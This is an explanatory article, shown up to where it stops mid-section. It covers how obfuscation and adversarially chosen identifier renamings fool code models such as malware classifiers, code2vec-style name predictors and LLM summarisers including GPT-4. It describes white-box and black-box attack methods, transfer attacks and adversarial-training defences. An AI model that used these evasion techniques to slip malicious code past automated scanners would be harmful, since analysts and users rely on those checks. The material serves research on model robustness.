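# How source-code obfuscation misleads malware classifiers and program summarisers

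## How models read programs, and what obfuscation changes

Obfuscation means rewriting a program to make it harder to understand without changing what it does. *Layered obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) traces the concept to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest of 1984, which gave awards for creatively ugly programs. Companies have since used it to protect code they sell, and malware writers use it to get past analysts and scanners. For most of that time, its targets were people and hand-written analysis tools. Trained models now do some of this analysis, and they read code differently from both people and those tools.

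*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *downstream model* for a trained model that takes a program as input and performs a task on it. The paper's two examples are the malware classifier and the program summariser. A malware classifier outputs a verdict, or a score, for whether a program is malicious. Security teams use classifiers where files arrive faster than people can inspect them. A wrong verdict lets a malicious file through or blocks a harmless one.

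A program summariser outputs a name or description for what a piece of code does. VirusTotal, a service that scans files people upload, launched one called Code Insight in 2023. It first handled scripts for PowerShell, the command language of Windows. VirusTotal's *Code Insight Expands to Uncover Risks Across the Software Supply Chain* (2025) announced that it could also handle browser extensions and packages from public registries such as npm, where JavaScript programmers share code. Two weeks later, VirusTotal released a tool for malware analysts, described in *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025). The analyst submits code that a decompiler has partly reconstructed from a finished program and gets back an account of what it does. That autumn, VirusTotal (2025) tested model-written summaries as a fast first pass over new files, on a day when it received 9,981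 previously unseen programs in Apple's executable format. It later added another company's tool for analysing Visual Studio Code editor extensions, as described in *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026).

When a summariser makes a mistake, an analyst or another program relies on a wrong description. This can be harder to catch than a classifier's wrong verdict, because a fluent but wrong description looks much like a correct one.

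### One function, four readers

The harmless Python function below adds up a list of prices and applies a tax rate. It is named `f` because a summariser would have to supply a good name.

```python
def f(prices, tax_rate):
    subtotal = 0
    for price in prices:
        subtotal = subtotal + price
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

And here it is with its variables renamed:

```python
def f(a, b):
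    c = 0
    for d in a:
        c = c + d
    return c * (1 + b)
```

Python's compiler turns the function into instructions for an interpreter. According to the Python documentation, the instruction that fetches a local variable identifies it by its position in a table of names. In the first version, the table holds `prices` at position 0, `tax_rate` at 1, `subtotal` at 2 and `price` at 3. In the second, it holds `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` at the same positions. The instructions are identical and only the table differs. (Renaming a parameter does break calls that pass it by name, as in `tax_rate=0.2`, so whoever renames it has to fix those calls too.) Names can therefore survive compilation without affecting the instructions. Xu and colleagues point out that compiled C and C++ programs keep the names of global variables and functions by default, and that Java's compiled form keeps names as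 well.

**A model reading tokens.** A language model receives the function as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text. The tokeniser chooses these chunks based on how often character sequences occur in a large body of text, not on the programming language's grammar. It might split `subtotal` into `sub` and `total`, but the splits vary between models. The renaming replaces several words about shopping and tax with single letters and leaves the keywords, numbers and operators unchanged.

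Code models can be sensitive even to spacing. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested nine models on bug fixing, summarisation and translation, using Java and Python programs with changes that a compiler ignores, such as an extra space before a name or a switch from `snake_case` to `camelCase`. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the best performer, a changed input flipped the result between correct and incorrect 6.09% of the time on average, and up to 60% of the time under one rule. Flips went both ways, so each rule shifted average accuracy across the nine models by only −2.90 to +0.32 percentage points. The models are of the 2024 generation, and the changes were not chosen to mislead them, but an attacker could try to exploit this sensitivity.

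**A model reading the syntax tree.** Some models take a program as an abstract syntax tree, which a parser builds from the source text. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenisers, describes the tree's internal nodes as grammatical constructs such as loops and assignments, and its leaves as the smallest units of the source text. The documentation of LibCST, a Python library for editing code, shows the tree for a one-line call followed by a comment. The tree omits the comment and the spacing but keeps the name of the called function as a label on its node. The two versions of the example above give trees of exactly the same shape, with different labels. Renaming would not affect a model that used only the shape, but it can affect one that also uses the labels. Misleading comments cannot reach either model through the tree.

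Most programmers would understand the first version at a glance but have to work through the second. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, describe familiar names as "beacons" that let a reader guess at the purpose of code without tracing every line. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates short functions and asked what each would output for a given input. The students were right 40.46% of the time on the original code. Accuracy fell by 1.78 percentage points with meaningless names and by 2.44 with plausible but misleading ones. These differences amount to only two or three answers, since the 600 answers were spread over five versions of the code, so they show little about accuracy. The effect on time was clearer, with students averaging 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on obfuscated code.

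None of the four readers can tell from the second version that the numbers are prices. The same arithmetic could compute a sum of deposits with interest, so a summariser that has only the logic can at best report that the function adds up a list and scales the total. Names carry information about purpose that the logic does not contain, so a summariser is right to use them when they are not meant to mislead.

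### Three classes of obfuscation

The usual classification of obfuscation techniques comes from a 1997 paper, *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, in which Collberg, Thomborson and Low sought to protect legitimate software. They were concerned with Java developers, who distributed programs over the internet in a form that tools could easily turn back into readable code. A competitor could copy an algorithm, and a small firm would struggle to detect the copying and struggle even more to sue. The developer could keep the program on a server, which would make it slower, or encrypt it, which works only if special hardware does the decrypting. Collberg and colleagues judged automatic obfuscation the most practical protection. Obfuscation is now routine. Xu and colleagues note that ProGuard, a common tool for Android apps, scrambles names by default, and that stripping names also makes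 programs smaller. A classifier that treated obfuscation as proof of malice would therefore flag a great deal of ordinary commercial software.

Collberg and colleagues also gave a formal definition. If a program P finishes normally, its rewritten version P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P crashes or runs for ever, P′ may do anything. "Observable behaviour" here means what the user experiences, so P′ may create files or send messages that P does not, provided the user never notices. That allowance does no harm when a firm is guarding its own product, but unnoticed files and messages are most of what matters in malware analysis. The stricter term *semantics-preserving transformation* is more useful there. It means a change to source code that leaves the program's behaviour the same.

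They rated each transformation on three scales. Potency is how much more complex the program becomes for a human reader, calculated as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where E is a measure of complexity, P is the original program and P′ is the transformed one. Resilience is how well the change withstands *deobfuscation*, which turns obfuscated code back into a more readable form. Cost is the extra time and memory the program needs when it runs. They rated scrambling names as "one-way" for resilience, because the old names are gone from the program, and "free" for cost. "One-way" is a little strong, since Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that used the remaining clues to restore around 80% of the names in apps obfuscated with ProGuard. The scales date from 1997, and none of them measures the effect on a trained model.

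*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2025) sorts nineteen techniques into three classes that follow the 1997 scheme. *Layout* obfuscation changes the surface of the text, as in the renaming above. *Data-flow* obfuscation changes how the program stores or encodes values. For example, the `1` in the last line of the tax function could become `3 - 2`. *Control-flow* obfuscation disguises the order in which the program's steps run. One such technique, flattening, would cut the function into numbered blocks and add a variable that determines which block runs next, so the loop would no longer be visible as a loop.

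Several of these classes include *readability-level features*, parts of the source code that affect how a person reads it but not what the program does: names, comments, spacing, and inserted statements that have no effect. These features are the easiest to change, and most attacks on models start with them.

| Change | Class | Readability-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `subtotal` to `c` | Layout | Yes |
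| Delete a comment, or add a false one | Layout | Yes |
| Alter spacing where the grammar allows it | Layout | Yes |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | Layout | No |
| Write `3 - 2` in place of `1` | Data flow | No |
| Flatten the function into numbered blocks | Control flow | No |
| Insert a statement that has no effect | Control flow or layout, depending on the author | Yes |

The last row reflects a real disagreement about how to classify inserted code. Collberg and colleagues treat dead code as a control-flow transformation because their version hides the real execution path behind irrelevant branches, and the nineteen-technique study does the same. Xu and colleagues classify junk instructions as layout obfuscation. Srikant and colleagues avoid the question by dividing changes into *replacements* and *insertions*. Their example of an insertion is an added print statement, which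 preserves behaviour only if the printed text is ignored. Anyone comparing results for "layout obfuscation" across studies should check whether each study includes inserted code in that category.

### Why models learn surface cues

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on examples with known answers. The model can reduce its errors by using any feature of the input that helps predict the answer, such as a loop or the spelling of a variable name, and training does not inherently favour one over the other.

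Names predict well because programmers usually choose ones that describe what the code does, since they and their colleagues will have to read it later. Xu and colleagues describe meaningful, uniform naming as a requirement of good practice in most languages. A model can connect `tax_rate` with tax in one association, but it needs several steps of tracing to work out what a loop computes. *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (2022) describes systems that strengthen the link between names and meaning by splitting names at their underscores or capitals before the tokeniser runs, so that the ordinary words inside them stay whole. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that language models looking for security flaws depend heavily on regularities in names (such as `isAdmin`), layout and the way data appears, and that they do not formally work through what the code does.

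All of this works as long as the programmer had a reason to be honest. Malware writers have a reason to mislead, and they can easily change every name in their code. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a certain naming style occurs in 60% of the harmless programs in the training data and 3% of the malicious ones. Seeing that style should then multiply the odds that a program is harmless by 20, and a well-trained classifier will learn roughly that factor. If attackers then adopt the style in everything they write, the true factor falls to 0.6, which makes the style weak evidence of malice, but the classifier keeps multiplying by about 20 until someone retrains it.

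If this argument is right, models should be vulnerable to changed names, but it is unclear how vulnerable, because a model may also have learned to use the code's logic where that predicts the answer. A false name should do more harm than a missing one, since a missing name only removes evidence. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small language models on the functions that the undergraduates had worked on, with the same task of predicting the output. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 63.8% right on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.6% to 23.4% with meaningless names, then dropped to 12.4% with misleading ones. Le and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from a mild disturbance discouraging superficial pattern matching.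 Not every model did worse with misleading names than with meaningless ones; DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 13.4% with both. The test also used only 20 functions and models far below the current frontier. Still, the strongest model lost 12 points on a task where the students lost between two and three, which is about what we would expect if it relied on names more than people do.

### Attackers, defences and how to count failures

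*Evasion* means changing an input so that an already trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. How hard that is depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each possible change to a program would affect the output. The 2021 work by Srikant and colleagues takes this approach, treating the choice of where to edit and what to write as an optimisation problem. A *black-box* attacker can only submit programs and see the answers, which may be a full score or just a verdict, and has to search by trial and error. Commercial scanners mostly face black-box attackers, but white-box results still show what a well-informed attacker could do.

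The *attack success rate* is the share of initially correct outputs that become wrong after the change. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 programs correctly, and 200 of those flip after obfuscation, the rate is 25%. The 200 programs it got wrong from the start do not count. For a classifier, "wrong" means the wrong verdict. For a summariser, studies differ on how much a name or description may change before it counts as wrong, so the rates are hard to compare unless the studies count the same thing. The *TokDrift* figure of 6.09% also includes wrong outputs that became right, so it is not an attack success rate.

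A classifier that gives a score needs a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. Measuring *recall at a fixed false positive rate* prevents testers from improving the result just by lowering the threshold. They set it so that only a given share of harmless items is flagged, say 1%, and then report the share of malicious items caught. With 10,000 harmless files, that allows 100 false alarms. If 450 of 500 malicious files score above the threshold, recall is 90%. If obfuscation pushes 150 of those 450 below it, recall drops to 60% with the number of false alarms unchanged. The chosen rate matters in practice because a registry that checks a million harmless files would have 10,000 false alarms to deal with at 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

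The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on examples altered to fool it so that it resists similar alterations. The strict version alternates between finding the permitted rewriting of each program that most raises the model's error and adjusting the model to lower its error on those rewritings. This breaks the link between the surface cue and the answer, because the training data now contains malicious programs with innocent-looking names. However, a model trained against renaming won't necessarily resist flattening, which is a different kind of alteration.

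Most of the models discussed here perform *static analysis*, which means they judge a program by reading its code. *Dynamic analysis* means running the program and observing what it does. Renaming a variable doesn't change which files a program opens or which servers it contacts, so readability-level changes don't affect dynamic analysis. But running every file in a sealed environment takes time and machines, and a program may do nothing suspicious during the test if it waits for a certain date or detects that it is being monitored.

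## A function-name summariser fooled by a few chosen words

In 2021 Srikant and colleagues proposed treating obfuscations as *adversarial* changes, which are chosen to make a model fail. Their formulation of the attacker's problem applies to any programming language and any downstream model, including malware classifiers, but they tested it only on a summariser that predicted a function's name from its body. The model got about 30% of the words in the names wrong when they changed one well-chosen place in each Python function, and none wrong when they changed places at random.

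### Earlier attacks on models of code

Other groups had already shown that harmless-looking edits could break models of code. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked models that identify a program's author from coding style. Their search tried small rewrites, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and used the model's scores to decide which to keep. The attack reduced the accuracy of two such models from over 88% to 1% on programs by 204 entrants in Google's Code Jam competition. Quiring and colleagues did not call this obfuscation, and they avoided the usual obfuscation methods because readers notice them at once and because those methods cannot make code look like a specific other person's work. They also left the layout alone, since anyone can change it with a formatting tool.

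Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked models closer to a program summariser. Their main target was code2vec, which predicts the name of a Java method from its syntax tree and the names in it. In one example, code2vec names a sorting method `sort` with 98.54% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` changes it to `escape`, with 100% confidence. The name `ttypes` suggests nothing in particular to a programmer. Yefet and colleagues found it by using the model's parameters to calculate which name would move the prediction furthest towards the answer they wanted. When they sought any wrong answer rather than a specific one, renaming a single variable changed 94% of the predictions that had been correct.

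An attacker can also fool a model without access to its parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, attacked models that sorted C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming exercises they solved. Their attack repeatedly tried random new names for identifiers in a program, keeping a name if it made the model less confident in the right answer, and sometimes even if it didn't. It fooled a token-based model on 71.3% of programs and a syntax-tree model on 92.1%, even though the syntax-tree model was more accurate on unaltered code. The trees still contained the names as labels, so the extra structure gave no protection. In one program, renaming the variable `sushu` (romanised Chinese for "prime number") to `maxindex` was enough to change the model's answer.

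Srikant and colleagues built most directly on *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), which gave the attacker a wider range of edits, including inserted statements. Its method calculated which word to write but chose the location at random.

### Where to edit and what to write

The 2021 paper makes both decisions part of one problem. A *site* is a place in the program that allows a harmless change, either a name or a gap where a new statement could go. *Site selection* is the choice of which sites to change, up to a limit of k. *Site perturbation* is the choice of the word to put at each one. The paper's toy function looks like this:

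```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites. Two are the variables `b` and `r`, and three are gaps for a print statement, one before the first line of the body, one between the two lines and one at the end. The altered version in the paper uses two of the five:

```python
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

In the illustration, the model names the original function correctly as `foo` and the altered one `delete`. The paper describes the change with one equation:

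P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

- P is the original program, a sequence of n tokens. Each token is a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry for every word in a vocabulary Ω. The entry for the token's own word is 1 and the rest are 0.
- z is a list of n zeros and ones. A 1 at position i means that the attacker changes position i.
- u is a list of n one-hot vectors. The vector at position i, written uᵢ, picks out the word from Ω that would go there.
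- The 1 in (1 − z) stands for a list of n ones, and the dot means multiplying position by position.
- P′ is the altered program. The attacker may change at most k sites, which the paper writes as a limit on the sum of z.

For the toy function, n is 12. The sequence includes the three gaps but leaves out brackets and spacing. It also leaves out the function's name, because the model has to predict it.

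| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | `def` | gap | `b` | `=` | `0` | gap | `r` | `=` | `b` | `+` | `5` | gap |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word chosen by u | | | `world` | | | | | | `world` | | | `set` |
| P′ | `def` | gap | `world` | `=` | `0` | gap | `r` | `=` | `world` | `+` | `5` | `print("set")` |

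At position 4, z is 0, so the equation gives (1 − 0) times the old token plus 0 times the new one, and the equals sign stays. At position 3, z is 1, so `world` replaces the old token `b`. Position 9 has to change along with position 3 because both hold the same variable, and renaming only one would break the program.

The notation is slightly loose here. The ones in z add up to 3, but the attacker has changed only two sites, because the paper counts `b` as a single site. k makes most sense as a limit on the number of names and gaps changed, however often each name occurs.

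The attacker must still find the z and u that do the most damage. Srikant and colleagues measure damage with a *loss*, a number they calculate from the model's output, and the attacker tries to make this loss as low as possible. They base it on cross-entropy, the measure of error that the model's training reduces, but in effect reverse the sign, so a lower loss means a larger error for the model.

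### Searching without trying every combination

Even the three-line toy function has too many combinations to try one by one. There are ten ways to choose two of its five sites. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each pair of sites allows 100 million pairs of words, for a total of one billion altered programs.

Training a neural network avoids this kind of trial and error by using a *gradient*, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number. But z and u contain only yes-or-no choices, and a variable can't be renamed slightly. Srikant and colleagues therefore allow fractions during the search, so an entry of z may be 0.7, and a word may be 60% `world` and 40% `get`. No real program corresponds to that mixture, but the model can still process it, because it first turns every word into a list of numbers, and two such lists can be blended. The search repeatedly moves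 all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls them back within the permitted limits. At the end, it treats the fractions as probabilities and draws definite sites and words from them.

Adjusting the sites and the words at the same time can leave the search stuck on a mediocre pair that no small adjustment improves, because how useful a site looks depends on the word currently there, and vice versa. The paper's remedy is to alternate between improving the sites with the words held fixed and improving the words with the sites held fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation, but the search needed fewer rounds.

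The loss is also difficult to search because it is jagged. A tiny step can change it sharply, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. *Randomised smoothing* replaces the loss at each point with its average over several random nearby points. This mostly cancels out narrow spikes and dips, leaving the broader slope for the search to follow.

The paper compares the attacks on a short Python method that copies its arguments into an object's fields, for which the model correctly predicts the name `call`. When the site was random and only the replacement word was calculated, the attack renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, and the prediction did not change. When the search also chose the site, it renamed the argument `a` to `copies`, again without effect. With smoothing, it renamed the same argument to `datetime`, and the model's output changed to `create`.

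### What the experiment found

Srikant and colleagues used a well-known collection of about 150,000 Python programs and another of about 700,000 Java programs, which they split into functions. Their model was of the *sequence-to-sequence* type. It takes in a function's tokens in order and then produces a name one word at a time, so `set_item` comes out as `set` followed by `item`. They allowed six kinds of edit:

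- renaming a local variable
- renaming a function's parameter
- renaming a field of an object
- replacing `True` or `False` with a comparison that has the same value
- inserting a print statement
- adding dead code behind a condition

They left out two edits from the earlier work, unrolling a loop once and wrapping code in an error handler, because these barely affected the model.

The model was not strong, with an F1 score of 34.3 out of 100 on the whole dataset. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that the model predicts. The attacks covered only functions whose full name the model had predicted correctly, 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the edits, but the results describe only the minority of functions on which the model worked.

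The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for the alternating search.

| Language and limit on sites | Random site, random word | Random site, chosen word (earlier method) | Chosen site, chosen word | The same with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 1 site | 0.00 | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Python, 5 sites | 0.00 | 37.50 | 43.53 | 51.68 |
| Java, 1 site | 0.00 | 22.93 | 25.95 | 29.08 |
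| Java, 5 sites | 0.00 | 33.16 | 33.41 | 40.53 |

Most of the damage comes from choosing the word, although the paper presents site selection as its main advance. With one site in Python, putting a calculated word at a random site raises the rate from zero to nearly 20%. Choosing the site adds about 3 points, and smoothing, which improves the search, adds another 7. With five sites in Java, site selection alone adds a quarter of a point. Making more edits brings diminishing returns. In Python, the full method reaches about 50% with five sites and only about 60% with twenty.

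Srikant and colleagues calculate these percentages from the words in the predicted names, not from the number of functions. If an edit changes a predicted name from `set_item` to `get_item`, one of its two words becomes wrong. If every name had two words and 30% of all the words went wrong, the share of functions with a wrong name could range from 30%, if the errors came in pairs, to 60%, if no name had more than one. MIT News' *Toward deep-learning models that can reason about code more like humans*, published in April 2021, reported that the model "failed a third of the time" after a single edit. In slides for a doctoral thesis defence, Srikant (2023) also gave the figure as 30% of programs. Both accounts simplify the paper's word-level measure.

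The zero for random changes also needs careful interpretation. It suggests that ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles names without regard to any model, would not harm this summariser. With code2vec, however, Yefet and colleagues found that random names from the training vocabulary changed 65.9% of correct predictions, compared with 94% for calculated names. Part of the difference between the two experiments comes from the set-up, since Yefet and colleagues gave random renaming as many attempts on each method as calculated renaming and counted it a success if any attempt worked. code2vec also had to choose among roughly 200,000 possible names, so a small change could easily move its prediction to a neighbouring one. In both experiments, chosen words did more harm than random ones. How much harm random words do seems to depend on the model, and random renaming does hurt some later language-model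 summarisers.

### Retraining the model on altered functions

Srikant and colleagues then used their attack for adversarial training and compared the resulting model with one trained against the earlier method. All the figures are for one site in Python.

| Training | Attacked with the earlier method | Attacked with chosen sites | Attacked with chosen sites and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
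| Against the earlier method | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Against chosen sites with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training against the strongest attack more than halved its success rate, from 30.25% to 13.75%, and also gave the best protection against the weaker attacks. But about one word in seven still went wrong after a single edit. All three attacks used the same six kinds of edit, so the table doesn't show how well the retrained model would handle a kind that wasn't in its training.

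Retraining can also make a model worse at its ordinary task. Yefet and colleagues measured this for several defences of code2vec. They calculated F1 only on methods that the original model named correctly, so the original model scores 100. The last column gives the share of predictions that an attacker could change by renaming one variable.

| Defence | F1 on unaltered code | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
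| None | 100 | 94.0% |
| Hide the name that fits its surroundings least | 97.9 | 25.7% |
| Adversarial training from the start | 95.0 | 31.2% |
| Brief adversarial training at the end | 85.1 | 86.4% |
| Train and run without variable names | 90.4 | 0% |

Adversarial training from the start lowered F1 by five points and made training about three times slower. Adding it as a final step was worse on both counts. Hiding the name that fits least with the others seems the best trade-off, and it needs no retraining, but Yefet and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about that defence. An attacker who did know could look for a harmful name that also fits in. `upperhexdigits` stands out in a sorting method, and a less conspicuous name might have fooled the summariser too.

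Zhang, Li and colleagues preserved accuracy better. They mixed 2,000 altered programs into a training set of about 39,000, and their attack's success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% for the token-reading model and from 92.1% to 54.7% for the tree-reading one. Accuracy on unaltered programs rose by about a point for the first model and barely changed for the second. With more altered programs, the models tended to become harder to fool but less accurate.

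Removing names altogether gets a perfect score in the table only because the attack could change nothing but variable names. Srikant and colleagues tried a similar defence, training their model with placeholders in place of variable and parameter names. F1 on the whole dataset dropped a little, from 33.74 to 30.90, so the model had depended on those names less than one might expect. The strongest one-site attack still succeeded 31.43% of the time. The attacker had six kinds of edit available and could often put a misleading word somewhere else.

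### Do the edits really change nothing?

An inserted print statement adds to the program's output, and it is half of the attack in the toy example. Srikant and colleagues concede in an appendix that a print statement probably changes a function's meaning for summarisation. When they exclude this edit, the one-site rate in Python falls from 30.25% to 26.46%, and the five-site rate hardly changes, from 51.68% to 51.24%. The main finding therefore holds without print statements, although the paper's remark that they make no difference is slightly too strong for the one-site case.

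Renaming an object's fields is safe only if the attacker can also change the class that defines them and any other code that uses them. A malware author who controls the whole program can do that, but someone slipping a few lines into a large shared project may not be able to.

The changes are also meant to go unnoticed by people, and the paper uses the small number of edited sites as a proxy for this. But a reviewer might well wonder why a method that has nothing to do with dates has arguments called `datetime`. Quiring and colleagues, by contrast, tested their rewrites on 15 people, who found it hard to tell altered code from unaltered code. The search that produced these rewrites had ruled out junk code and unusual syntax from the start.

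### What the attacker needs to know

This is a white-box attack because its search follows gradients, which requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker without them could in principle submit many programs to the model and train an imitation on its answers. Yefet and colleagues mention this route, but they found little evidence that altered programs that fooled one of their models would fool another trained on the same data.

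Black-box attacks avoid the problem. Quiring and colleagues and Zhang, Li and colleagues used the scores a model returned. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included summarisers among its targets and used only the text of each summary. Its attack changed names and structure, and succeeded more often than four earlier methods on three small pre-trained models.

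They present the attack as a way to test models under controlled conditions rather than as a demonstration against a live service. It compares each new summary with a correct one from the benchmark, although a malware author, who knows what the program does, could write the correct summary instead. Their test of success is also lenient. An attack succeeds when the new summary no longer shares any run of four words with the reference, so even an accurate paraphrase could count as a success.

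### Why the result does not carry over to malware directly

Srikant and colleagues introduce their work with the example of an attacker who disguises a malicious program as a harmless one. MIT News repeated the warning that this might deceive a malware detector. Neither the paper nor the article reports a test on malware, and there are reasons to expect the numbers for malware to be different.

A function-name predictor chooses among thousands of answers, many of them close in meaning, while a malware classifier typically chooses between two. Any wrong name counts as a success for the attacker. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two models that had to fill a blank with the right variable from at most a handful of candidates. These attacks succeeded 42% and 16% of the time, compared with 94% for code2vec. They suggest the number of options as one explanation, alongside differences in the models'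 design and size, so the comparison is only weak evidence that having fewer options makes a model harder to fool.

Many malware classifiers examine compiled files or records of what a program did when it ran, and both may lack local variable names. This experiment is much closer to classifiers that read scripts, and researchers have since attacked real detectors of that kind. The 2021 paper does show that a model can give the right answer on ordinary code while relying on a word that an attacker can change.

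### From name predictors to prompted language models

The summariser in this experiment belongs to an earlier generation. According to the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), sequence-to-sequence models that processed code one token at a time gave way to transformers, which relate distant parts of a program directly. Since 2022, large language models have become dominant. Trained on huge amounts of code and ordinary text, they can summarise a function on request, without special training for the task. *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) also describes large pre-trained transformers replacing early encoder-decoder models. Current summarisers also write sentences rather than a two-word name.

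In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave much larger models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, Python functions that the 2021 attack had altered to fool the small model. The attackers had no access to the larger models' parameters and had not designed the edits for them. Each model had to choose a function's name from a list of 500 that included the right one. This was easier than choosing from the roughly 14,000 names in the full dataset, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard their attack success rates as lower bounds. The altered functions misled every model tested, with a success rate of at least 21% on GPT-4.

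This result weakens the objection that the attack needs gradients, since gradients from a small, freely available model were enough to cause errors in a large closed one. It also contrasts with the poor transfer that Yefet and colleagues saw between their models. Some of the 21% may reflect sensitivity to any change in the text rather than to the chosen words in particular.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried defences that required no retraining. Adding examples of altered code to the model's instructions, or telling it to undo such alterations first, brought the rate on GPT-4 down to 14%. Instructions that a language model wrote after seeing pairs of altered and original functions brought it down to 4%. The altered functions stayed the same throughout, so an attacker who knew about the new instructions and searched for edits that still worked might do better.

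## Language-model summarisers when names are removed or misleading

A language model may summarise a function based on what the code does or by expanding the function's name. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary code because programmers choose names that describe what their functions do. Several research groups have tried to separate them by altering the names and checking how the summaries change.

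### One function in five versions

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, made an early attempt. The models they tested are now of historical interest only, but the design is still useful. They took about 15,000 Python functions from CodeXGLUE, a benchmark that pairs code from GitHub with descriptions by the original programmers. They removed comments, which about a third of the functions had, and compared five versions of each function:

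- the original
- one with an obfuscated function name, in which each letter moves one place along the alphabet, so `get` becomes `hfu`
- one with the name of a different function
- one without code structure, which keeps names and text strings but no keywords, operators or punctuation
- one without a body, which keeps only the opening line with the function's name and parameters

The table gives each model's BLEU-4 score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many single words and sequences of up to four words a summary shares with the programmer's description. CodeT5 is a small model trained for code. The second CodeT5 column shows its scores after further training on functions altered in the same way. PaLM 2 and the two sizes of Llama 2 are general language models.

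| Version | CodeT5 | CodeT5, retrained | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.66 | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Obfuscated name | 11.59 | 14.80 | 18.72 | 20.09 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 13.12 | 15.69 | 19.53 | 21.23 |
| No structure | 13.96 | 16.57 | 11.92 | 15.11 | 18.42 |
| No body | 13.94 | 15.27 | 11.90 | 14.93 | 18.16 |

CodeT5 scored higher when given only a function's opening line than when given the whole function under an obfuscated name. Llama 2 (70B) kept four-fifths of its original score with the opening line alone, but lost only about one point when the name was wrong. Both Llama 2 results would make sense if the name and the body carry much of the same information, so that the model can summarise the function from either.

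Only the function's own name changed, so the body kept plenty of clues to what the function does. One of the paper's example functions extracts a video's ID from a YouTube address. After its name is obfuscated, its body still contains "youtube" several times and calls a function named `parse_query_param`.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that language models often rely more on function names, and on words that the code shares with the description, than on the code's structure. Their table supports this better for CodeT5 than for the larger models. PaLM 2 lost 7.3 points when the structure was removed, compared with 0.5 when the function name was obfuscated and 3.5 when it was wrong. Part of the 7.3-point loss may arise because the input was no longer valid Python, whereas the model was trained mostly on code that runs.

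Retraining raised CodeT5's score by 3.2 points with obfuscated names and by 1.8 points with wrong ones. A model can learn to ignore meaningless names, but nothing in a plausible wrong name distinguishes it from a correct one.

### Why a lower score need not mean less understanding

Suppose the tax function from the first section was named `calculate_total_price`, and its programmer described it as "Calculate the total price with tax". A model could produce "Calculate the total price" from the name alone, and all four words would match the description. Without the name, the model might write "Sums a list and multiplies the result by one plus a rate". This summary is accurate and is better evidence that the model used the function's body, but its BLEU score would be much lower because it shares only the word "the" with the description.

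Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated how much of each description also appeared in the code, and found that the models copied more than the programmers had. Summaries generally scored higher when the overlap was greater. Where the programmer's description shared nothing with the code, half of the summaries scored zero.

A fall in BLEU can therefore come from a correct paraphrase, a summary that gives the mechanics but misses the purpose, or a false summary. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, so synonyms can score well. It ranked the models and versions in much the same order as BLEU. The median score was about 84 between a summary and its own reference and 75 between a summary and the reference for an unrelated function, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. They recommend adding human evaluation because neither measure captures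 whether a summary is accurate or useful.

### Removing every name

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, went further by replacing the names of classes, methods and variables together. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on Python code from ClassEval, which contains whole classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems.

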